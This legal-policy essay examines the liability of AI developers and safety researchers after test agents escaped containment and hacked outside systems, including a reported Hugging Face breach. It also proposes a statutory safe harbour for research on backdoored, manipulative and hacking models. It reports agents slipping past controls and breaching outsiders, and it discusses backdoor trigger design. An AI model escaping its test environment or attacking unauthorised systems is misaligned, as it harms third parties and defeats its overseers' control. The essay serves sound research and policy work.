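The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations, which could include evaluators. On October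 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing, and it calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. California wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging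 Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-crime statute. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

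Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), and they appear to have filed none by early December. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the federal hacking statute to "AI agent operators."

### Whether a mistaken tester commits a computer crime

A model can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to prove what a person intended. The main federal hacking offenses require intent to gain unauthorized access. A tester who sincerely believes the target is a simulation they have permission to attack lacks that intent, even if a more careful person would have checked. The result is similar in Britain, where the basic hacking offense requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorized.

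Attacking one's own practice server isn't a crime, so there is no criminal intent to transfer if the attack reaches someone else's system. A prosecutor might compare the case to one in which someone shoots at one person and hits another, but courts treat that as an intentional crime against the person hit because the shooter meant to commit the crime against somebody.

Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), legal experts say a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, partly because nothing suggests the companies designed their models to hack outsiders.

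OpenAI's position is a little weaker than Anthropic's because of the warnings in May. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents have got past an internal control is different from knowing they will break into another company. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge, but OpenAI says its staff failed to connect the warnings, which looks more like carelessness.

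LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm." LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission," and defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which would include a university that fine-tunes someone else's model.

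A tester's legal position changes once they realize a target is real. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Someone who reads the log after five hours, sees a real company's name and lets the agent continue could have the intent that was missing at the start. A team that never reads its logs avoids this knowledge but makes negligence much easier to prove.

### Negligence

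Negligence doesn't require any intent to break in. The main question is usually whether the team took reasonable precautions.

American courts sometimes assess precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. If a $1,500 check of a test network would remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, skipping the check is negligent because the expected loss is $5,000.

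Anthropic named several precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before testing, watched the logs in real time, and reviewed the records more thoroughly. These look like small burdens compared with the harm from a break-in, and a plaintiff would probably quote the list. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but they often don't exclude a company's own analysis of what went wrong. It would be a pity if lawyers therefore discouraged such reports, because other laboratories can learn a lot from them.

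A victim's biggest obstacle may be the type of loss. Negligence law readily compensates injuries and damaged property, but many American courts refuse claims between strangers for purely financial loss. Courts may treat the cost of investigating a break-in as purely financial, and they disagree about whether data counts as property. The federal hacking statute lets victims recover investigation costs, but it requires proof of a violation and excludes claims for negligent software design. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore have good evidence of carelessness and still struggle to recover its losses.

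### The argument for strict liability

Under strict liability, a team pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

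The policy argument for including tests of powerful hacking models is fairly strong. Few organizations run such tests, and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. OpenAI's agents also escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which no team could have repaired in advance. A company that had to pay for every escape would have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, or to invent precautions that a court wouldn't have thought to demand.

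Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked, though he hesitated to call the models tigers. The comparison would imply broader liability than he described, because under the common law a tiger's owner is usually liable for injuries even if the cage was locked.

But the Restatement's rule fits these incidents poorly because stolen data is not physical harm. It would fit better if an agent disabled equipment in a hospital. Reasonable care might also have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and OpenAI had warnings it could have followed up. Strict liability for testing alone could also lead companies to test less while training models just as fast. A legislature could avoid this by making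 developers strictly liable for escapes during training and internal use as well.

No American court seems to have ruled on the argument. Negligence fits better for now, but strict liability will become more persuasive if models start escaping from well-run tests. California's nuisance claim avoids some of these difficulties because a state can ask a judge to stop a danger to the public without showing that a particular victim lost money.

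### Publishing harmful weights

Tests usually reach outsiders by accident, but a team that publishes a model's weights does so deliberately. Turner and colleagues published the weights of their bad-advice models, though they could have approved each recipient or kept the models private.

| | Open release | Gated access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can study the model | Anyone | Approved applicants | The original team |
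| If a new danger appears | Nobody can recall the copies | The team can warn recipients and stop further downloads | The team can delete the weights |
| If a stranger causes harm | The team has to defend the decision to release | The team can show whom it approved and why | The team is exposed mainly if it failed to secure the weights |
| Best suited to | Weak models that others could easily recreate | Backdoored or manipulative models | Models tuned for biology or hacking |

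Releasing the Turner models openly was reasonable. People can get bad advice in many other places, and anyone with the training data could recreate the models cheaply. Restricting access would have slowed honest researchers without doing much to stop anyone else. The main risk is that people will use the models without knowing what they are.

Suppose a stranger copies the model trained on bad medical advice, removes the warning and offers it as a health app, and a user follows its advice and is badly hurt. The user first has to show that the injury would not have happened without the release. The team could reply that the stranger would have trained a similar model anyway, but it needs evidence that this particular stranger would have done so, not just that somebody could have.

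The team would then argue that the stranger's deception broke the chain of causation. Deliberate wrongdoing by someone else often breaks that chain, but not if the wrongdoing is the risk that made the release careless. Removing a clear warning from a weak research model and selling it as medical software is fairly hard to foresee. A criminal using a published hacking model to hack is much easier to foresee, so the team in case C could not rely on this argument.

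Publishers of dangerous information have had mixed results in court. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because product liability law didn't cover the book's ideas and the publisher had no duty to check them. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals. A safety team falls between these publishers, because it knows that its model's advice is wrong but doesn't want anyone to follow it.

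Current lawsuits over chatbots may clarify the liability rules. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes plaintiffs suing companies for product liability, negligence and wrongful death over conversations with their models. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT also pleads negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). These defendants offered the chatbots to the public themselves, so the cases are only a rough guide to what would happen to a laboratory if a stranger relabeled its model.

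### Insurance, indemnities and university cover

A research team's ordinary insurance may not pay for any of this. General liability policies typically cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and often exclude lost data. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder, so a team should ask whether it would also cover an attack by the team's own agent on someone else. Professional liability insurance may cover an outside evaluator accused of careless work. Insurance generally doesn't cover criminal fines, and California bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder caused willfully.

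If a developer hires a testing company, an indemnity in their contract can settle which of them pays when an agent escapes. The victim can still sue either of them, and the indemnity is worth only as much as the organization that gave it can afford to pay. A small evaluator that promises to cover a frontier developer's losses without a cap could go bankrupt after a single incident.

When employees are sued over work within the scope of their jobs, universities usually defend them and pay any damages. Unpaid students, visiting researchers and outside coauthors may not have this protection, and it may not extend to projects the university never approved. Before starting, a team should get written confirmation of coverage that lists the people involved and specifies whether it includes publishing the weights.

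### Case A: choosing the trigger

The laboratory in case A can reduce the risk to outsiders by using a long random phrase as the backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a year, an ordinary user might mention it by chance and receive flawed code. Even someone who downloaded an unlabeled copy would be very unlikely to type a long random phrase by accident. The experiment would be somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker might prefer a common trigger. The laboratory could study the version triggered by a year privately and publish only the version with the random phrase.

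The laboratory should also build the published version on a small, fairly old model that nobody would choose for serious programming. If a detection study needs a stronger model, gated access is worth the extra work. The laboratory would then have a list of recipients to warn if it later found that the model inserted flaws without the trigger.

These precautions matter because causation would not be a reliable defense. A plaintiff's software would fail only after a stranger had used the model and an attacker had found the flaw. But the laboratory designed that flaw to be exploitable, so a court could easily find an attack foreseeable.

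### Case C: containing the agent

The team in case C can no longer say that nobody expected a test to escape. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment rather than rely on an outside partner's assurance that this is impossible. An outside group with little money may be better off with a few machines that have no network connection than with a complicated cloud setup.

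The instructions should list the permitted targets, which Anthropic's instructions did not. Such a list is useful evidence of care, but it can't replace isolation, since a model may ignore it. Someone with the authority to stop a run at once also needs to watch the logs. If the agent does get out of the test environment, the team should stop every related run, preserve the records and notify the affected organizations within days, after getting legal advice about any duty to report a data breach.

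The team should keep the weights private and has a duty to store them securely. If a thief stole them from a badly secured server and used them in an attack, the team could argue that the theft broke the chain of causation. That argument would be weak if the model's main value to an outsider is criminal, because theft is the obvious risk of keeping such a model. A team that no longer needs the weights should delete them and keep only the scores and the records needed to defend its work.

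## How a statute could protect legitimate safety research

Much of the work in cases A to C is legal in the United States today only because no legislature has banned it. Tennessee's original bill would have made the first training run in case B a felony. Legislators could write a statute in several ways to punish people for building harmful models but not for studying them.

### Seven forms of protection

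| Form | Who gets protection | Burden of proof | When research can start | How an impostor would exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower mental element | Anyone without the forbidden aim | The prosecution proves the aim | At once | Hide the aim |
| Exclusion by purpose | Anyone with an approved purpose | Usually the prosecution, once the accused raises the issue | At once | Invent a research purpose after getting caught |
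| Defense based on conduct | Anyone who took the required steps | Often the accused | At once | Go through the steps for show |
| Advance authorization | People or organizations an official names | The accused shows the authorization | After the official decides | Get a job at an authorized organization |
| License | Any applicant who meets published standards | The accused shows the license | After a review, often months | Get a license for one project and use it for another |
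| Regulatory sandbox | Companies that negotiate an agreement | The company shows that the agreement covers its conduct | After the negotiation | Launch a product and call it a test |
| Charging policy | Anyone a prosecutor decides to spare | Nobody, because courts don't enforce it | At once | Persuade one prosecutor |

Any law against harmful AI should use a narrower mental element by default. It costs nothing to administer, and it protects a graduate student as well as it protects Google. It works badly for manipulation studies, where the researchers do intend to influence people, and it can let off someone who releases a dangerous model without caring what happens.

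A statute could exclude research by its purpose, as weapons law does with its peaceful-purpose test, and this would also cover manipulation studies. But purpose is easy to claim and hard to check, and a researcher may wait years for a court to decide what "bona fide research" means. Conduct is easier to check, because a court can find out whether a team locked its server or reported a flaw. If the statute provides only a defense, though, the court usually does this after police have seized the server.

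Advance permission gives researchers the most certainty and is the hardest protection for impostors to abuse. Authorization differs from a license mainly in that an official can refuse it at their discretion, whereas a license applicant who meets the standards can usually challenge a refusal. Both are slow, and neither helps a researcher whose model unexpectedly turns out to be harmful.

The Justice Department could publish a charging policy for AI safety research now, and it probably should, but the next attorney general could withdraw it in the middle of a three-year study.

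### How scientists get permission to study illegal drugs

For more than 50 years, Congress has let researchers handle drugs that are illegal for everyone else. Schedule I, the strictest of the five lists in the federal Controlled Substances Act, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), people may produce or possess these drugs only in federally approved studies.

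A researcher applies to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) with a written protocol. Under eCFR's *Research protocols*, the protocol must describe the investigator's qualifications, the purpose of the work, the amount of each drug, the place and the security arrangements, and include the institution's approval. A researcher who later wants to go beyond the protocol must submit a supplement, which officials process like a new application.

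The regulation on processing times, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the DEA 7 days to forward the application to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department then has 21 days to judge the applicant's competence and the merits of the protocol, or 30 for a clinical study. If the department approves, the DEA has 10 more days to issue a certificate or start proceedings to refuse one, and the applicant can demand a hearing. These deadlines total 38 days for a laboratory study.

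In practice, registration took an average of 105 days as of 2019, according to BrainFutures' *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment*. The National Institute on Drug Abuse told Congress that researchers have reported waits of more than a year, according to Marijuana Moment. The regulation has no penalty for officials who miss a deadline. They only have to tell the applicant in writing.

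Registration doesn't by itself settle a researcher's position under state law. Congress addressed this in a section of the U.S. Code, *Education and research programs of Attorney General*, which lets the attorney general exempt researchers from "State or Federal prosecution" for possessing, distributing or dispensing controlled substances. The DEA grants the exemption by letter. The researcher's petition has to explain the risks to participants and society, the precautions against them, and why the project needs the exemption. The letter sets limits, and acts within those limits stay protected permanently.

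The exemption for drug research is the closest American precedent for protecting AI safety research. It covers possessing, distributing and dispensing a drug, but doesn't mention making one. That gap matters because most of the work in this kind of AI research is making the dangerous model.

#### The 2025 changes

The U.S. *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) was mainly about punishing fentanyl dealers, but it also lets researchers start work sooner. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can send the DEA a notice and start 30 days later, without waiting for approval. If the scientist has no such registration, the DEA has 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse. The notice names the drug and the amount, and includes proof that the project qualifies and that state law allows it.

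To qualify, a project must either involve a drug that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for human trials or be funded or hosted by the health, defense or veterans department. A privately funded laboratory study usually has to use the old route.

The Act also allows colleagues at the same institution to work under one person's registration. The registered researcher names them and accepts responsibility for what they do with the drug, and the DEA has 30 days to object. Registered researchers can make small quantities of the drug for their own study without a separate manufacturing registration. If the government adds a substance to Schedule I during a study, a researcher who already has a Schedule I registration can carry on, provided they apply within 90 days to cover it.

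Without a rule like that, a ban can stop legitimate research, as happened in Britain. *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015) describes a team that was developing relatives of MDMA to treat involuntary movements in Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar chemicals as recreational drugs, and the government banned the whole family. The team had to stop because not all of its sites could afford the license. A ban on "AI that encourages self-harm" could likewise force a laboratory to stop halfway through building a detector for such AI.

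The faster American route took effect immediately, but the attorney general had until January 2026 to issue rules explaining how to use it. BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026) noted in February that the deadline had passed and that researchers still didn't know where to send a notice. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, which campaigns against drug prohibition, reported in July in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that its members had tried to give notice and received no help. The DEA's online list of new rules (2026), which runs to December 2, includes none that appear to carry out the research provisions. An AI statute should therefore work from its first day without agency action.

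Licensing also suits drugs better than models. An inspector can detect missing drugs by weighing what is in a safe, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. AI licensing could also involve many more people. The DEA had registered just over 590 Schedule I researchers as of December 2017, whereas anyone with a hundred dollars can fine-tune a small model. Adding a second drug to a registration takes the same documents as a new application, according to *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*. If AI licenses treated each hidden behavior like a separate drug, a project like *AuditBench*, which has 14, would need 14 sets of paperwork.

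### Why AI sandboxes don't help much

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some rules while a company tests a product under supervision. The law firm Epstein Becker Green traces the idea to Britain's financial regulator, which opened a sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Texas and Utah now run sandboxes for AI.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) lets participants test a system for up to 36 months, or longer with good cause. Participants first need approval from the state's technology department and from any agency that would normally regulate the product. During the test, the attorney general can't charge them under a law that the program has waived. They report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback.

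The program expressly covers research and training before deployment, so it could help in case B. But the state can't waive the prohibitions in the neighboring chapter, including the bans on AI that aims to encourage self-harm and on sexual chatbots that imitate children. A safety team that wanted to build such a chatbot to test a filter could get relief from other laws but would still be subject to the ban on these chatbots.

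Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, an applicant to Utah's program must show that its technology offers "potential substantial consumer benefits" that may outweigh the risks, and a model trained to manipulate people offers consumers no benefits. Agreements last 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the state can end one at any time for any reason.

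Utah's relief is also narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers only administrative enforcement by the state. Criminal law, federal law and injured people's right to sue are unaffected. The office also says it is less willing to test something when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. This is sensible for products but would exclude most research on dangerous behavior.

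Still, some of Utah's practices are useful. The state publishes its agreements, and it usually starts a medical AI under close human review and relaxes the review only when the results are good enough. It has also had to start consulting people earlier. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote in April 2026 to object to a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A working group from the board now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

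The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office for temporary waivers of federal regulations. It appears not to have passed. Because it covers agency rules, it would do little for a researcher worried about a criminal statute.

### A model clause

Congress could take the best parts of these schemes and leave out the waiting. A short clause might read:

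1. A law that forbids or penalizes making, having or providing an AI model because of the model's behavior or abilities does not apply to a person who trains, modifies, stores, runs, tests or shares a model in order to measure, detect or reduce harm from AI, and who meets conditions 2 to 5.
2. Before starting, the person writes a plan stating the research question, the behavior under study, the safeguards and who is responsible, and deposits it with a repository that NIST has listed or, until NIST lists one, with a notary. If the model shows seriously harmful behavior outside the plan, the person updates the plan within 30 days of noticing. A person who had no plan because they did not expect such behavior deposits one within the same period.
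3. The person takes reasonable precautions to keep the model secure, to keep it off computers whose owners have not agreed to the work, and to keep it away from people who have not consented on terms that an independent ethics board approved.
4. The person gives the model only to identified recipients who accept these conditions in writing, unless an independent reviewer finds in writing that public release is unlikely to cause serious harm.
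5. Within a year of finishing, the person publishes the findings or reports them to NIST, leaving out details that would help someone cause serious harm.
6. This section does not limit anyone's claim for harm they have suffered. It does not affect laws on child sexual abuse material, access to computers, biological or chemical materials, or exports.
7. A person who meets these conditions has a right to do the research free of prosecution or penalty under any federal, state or local law that paragraph 1 describes. Once the person produces the plan, the government must prove that they did not meet the conditions.

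The covered-activity clause lists "trains" first because existing provisions tend to omit it. Arkansas's exclusion covers adversarial testing but not training, and the drug exemption similarly doesn't cover manufacture. Including "stores" protects the person who runs the server. The clause leaves out "solely" so that a company keeps its protection if it later puts a detector into a product.

The clause requires researchers to deposit their plan before they start, because a plan written after an arrest proves very little. Nobody has to approve the plan, so the team can begin work the same day. To keep unpublished ideas confidential, the repository could accept a cryptographic fingerprint instead of the plan itself. This is a short code that would no longer match the document if anyone changed it.

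An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would similarly protect AI companies from antitrust law when they agree to delay a risky model, provided their only purpose is to reduce security risks and they notify the attorney general in writing beforehand.

The 30-day rule is for researchers like Betley and colleagues, who couldn't have described their model's behavior in advance. It is modeled on the drug law's treatment of substances that become illegal during a study, but it doesn't require an existing registration.

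A statute could require researchers to take reasonable precautions to contain the harmful models they train, so that careful researchers would not be criminally liable for an accident. There would be some uncertainty about what a jury would consider reasonable, which NIST could reduce by publishing examples of reasonable precautions.

Models would be released through gated access by default, with an exception that could allow open release of weak models, such as those trained on bad medical advice. The reviewer should come from outside the team and have no financial interest in the decision.

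A statute could require researchers to report their findings, since the public accepts some risk by permitting this research and should benefit from it. A duty to report would also make it harder to pose as a safety researcher, because an impostor would have to produce results that other researchers could read. Some companies will dislike the duty because they most want to keep their most alarming results to themselves, but NIST could receive those privately.

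**Harm to others.** Paragraph 6 leaves the ordinary law of negligence in place, so a stranger doesn't have to pay for the experiment.

**State and federal law.** A federal clause that covered only federal offenses would leave a researcher in Tennessee exposed to a state felony charge. Congress can override state law here. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states to pass or keep laws but can give private people rights that prevail over state law. Paragraph 7 therefore gives the researcher a right and doesn't address state prosecutors.

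General bills to override state AI laws may not achieve this. A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, would set uniform rules for developers but preserve state laws of general applicability, including criminal law. Lawyers could dispute whether a state law making it a felony to train a chatbot falls into that category. A state can also add the clause to its own law, much as a California statute, posted by the state's Attorney General, exempts authorized drug researchers from state prosecution.

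Paragraph 7 settles the burden-of-proof question that *McKelvey* leaves open for exceptions in separate clauses, but it doesn't prevent a search or an arrest. Congress could add a right to an early hearing before a judge, as Texas does for people sued under its AI law.

### The clause applied to cases A to D

Under the clause, the university laboratory in case A could train its backdoored model, run it and share it with named researchers, even if a future statute prohibited models that write malicious code. It could post the version with the long random trigger if a reviewer agreed. The clause would not protect the laboratory if it breached the terms of a company's fine-tuning service, because those terms are a contract, not a law against making a model. It also would not cover Britain's offense of supplying hacking tools.

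The team in Case B would benefit most. It could train both chatbots and test them on simulated users in any state, including one that had enacted Tennessee's felony provision. It could also let volunteers talk to the manipulative version once an ethics board had approved the consent form. The statute would not protect a secret experiment like the one on Reddit. This may rule out some valuable studies of how people behave when they don't know anyone is watching, but there is a strong argument against doing those studies with a model trained to manipulate.

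The clause fits the hacking half of case C fairly well. The team could tune its model and attack its own machines. If the agent escaped despite reasonable precautions, the team would still be protected from a charge of building the model, but the victim could sue and the ordinary hacking statutes would still apply.

The clause goes wrong in its biological half. It would let anyone who deposited a plan train a model to give the best possible help with a pathogen, and a court would decide only afterwards whether the security had been reasonable. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a few thousand lines of bad code, but it is a bad way to manage a file that could help someone start an epidemic, because a leak would be permanent. If Congress ever restricts such training, it should exclude the training from the clause and require a license instead, perhaps from the Pathogen Data Board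 that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Outside groups would also need access to the license, or only developers could check developers' claims.

The clause does not protect case D, because paragraph 6 does not change the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An abuser could easily write a dated plan, so testing for CSAM needs advance authorization on the British model and, in the United States, an exception to both federal statutes.

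### Institutions or independents

Restricting protection to universities and companies would make the research easier to supervise, because these institutions have ethics boards and security offices and can fire people. The drug rules also tend to favor institutions, since a protocol records institutional approval and the faster route is mostly open to federally funded research.

The argument against protecting only institutions is that outsiders find things insiders miss or would prefer not to publish. The Federation of American Scientists complains that neither the government nor independent researchers can validate companies' internal red-teaming, because companies don't release evaluations that others can reproduce. Protecting only institutions would make this worse and exclude some of the people who do this research best.

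The model clause covers independent researchers, which seems right for most behaviors, but they might struggle to find an ethics board or a reviewer. The statute could let a university sponsor them, much as a registered drug researcher can take responsibility for named colleagues. Universities may be reluctant to accept responsibility for people they don't employ, so Congress would probably have to pay some universities to do it.

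### Whether protection rewards large companies

People who distrust AI companies have good reason to scrutinize anything called a safe harbor. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, SB 3444, that would let a developer escape some lawsuits over disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. The developer would have to show it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a milder idea, giving some form of legal protection to companies that volunteer for testing by independent panels. California's version, SB 813, stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of protection.

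Those proposals would protect companies from liability to people their products hurt, whereas the model clause protects researchers from the state, and only while the model stays contained. It would therefore not protect a company that sells a dangerous chatbot. Large companies would still benefit more than small laboratories because they already have lawyers to write plans and staff to file reports. Keeping the plan to a page or two would reduce this advantage, while requiring insurance or proof of financial resources, as Utah does for its medical pilots, would increase it.

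### Whether a research exception invites abuse

Someone who wants to build a chatbot that drives people to suicide could deposit a plan calling it a study, but they would lose the plan's protection as soon as they let a stranger talk to the chatbot. A criminal who sells a hacking model to anonymous customers would also lose protection, because the clause requires identified recipients and written terms.

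The clause doesn't protect a person who builds a dangerous model, follows every condition and secretly intends to misuse it later, because that person isn't acting to reduce harm. But the government would have to prove this, and it would often fail. Legislators have to decide whether to let a few such people go free until they act or to put the burden of proof on every honest researcher. For a chatbot or bad code, the first option is much better, since the police can still charge the person with whatever they go on to do. For a pathogen, waiting could be a disaster, which is another reason to license that work.

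### Behaviors that nobody should train

Some people would go further and ban certain kinds of training for everyone, including researchers. Their argument is strongest when the training itself injures someone, as training on photographs of real child abuse does. A statute should not permit such training, even to build a better filter.

It is also fairly strong for the most dangerous biological abilities, because a thief needs to succeed only once and a laboratory may learn enough from a substitute. The laboratory could train a model on an obsolete or harmless organism and measure how quickly the model improves, or stop training once the model passes a threshold that would already block its release.

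Attackers won't obey a complete ban, and a government that has never seen a fully tuned model can only guess how much time it has to prepare. An exception for government-authorized work, like the one for smallpox, would keep the most dangerous models in one or two government facilities and allow outside scientists in to check the results.

The case for a total ban on training models to deceive, manipulate or encourage self-harm is weak. These behaviors already appear in ordinary products without deliberate training, and researchers can study them in a small model that would be of little use to anyone else.
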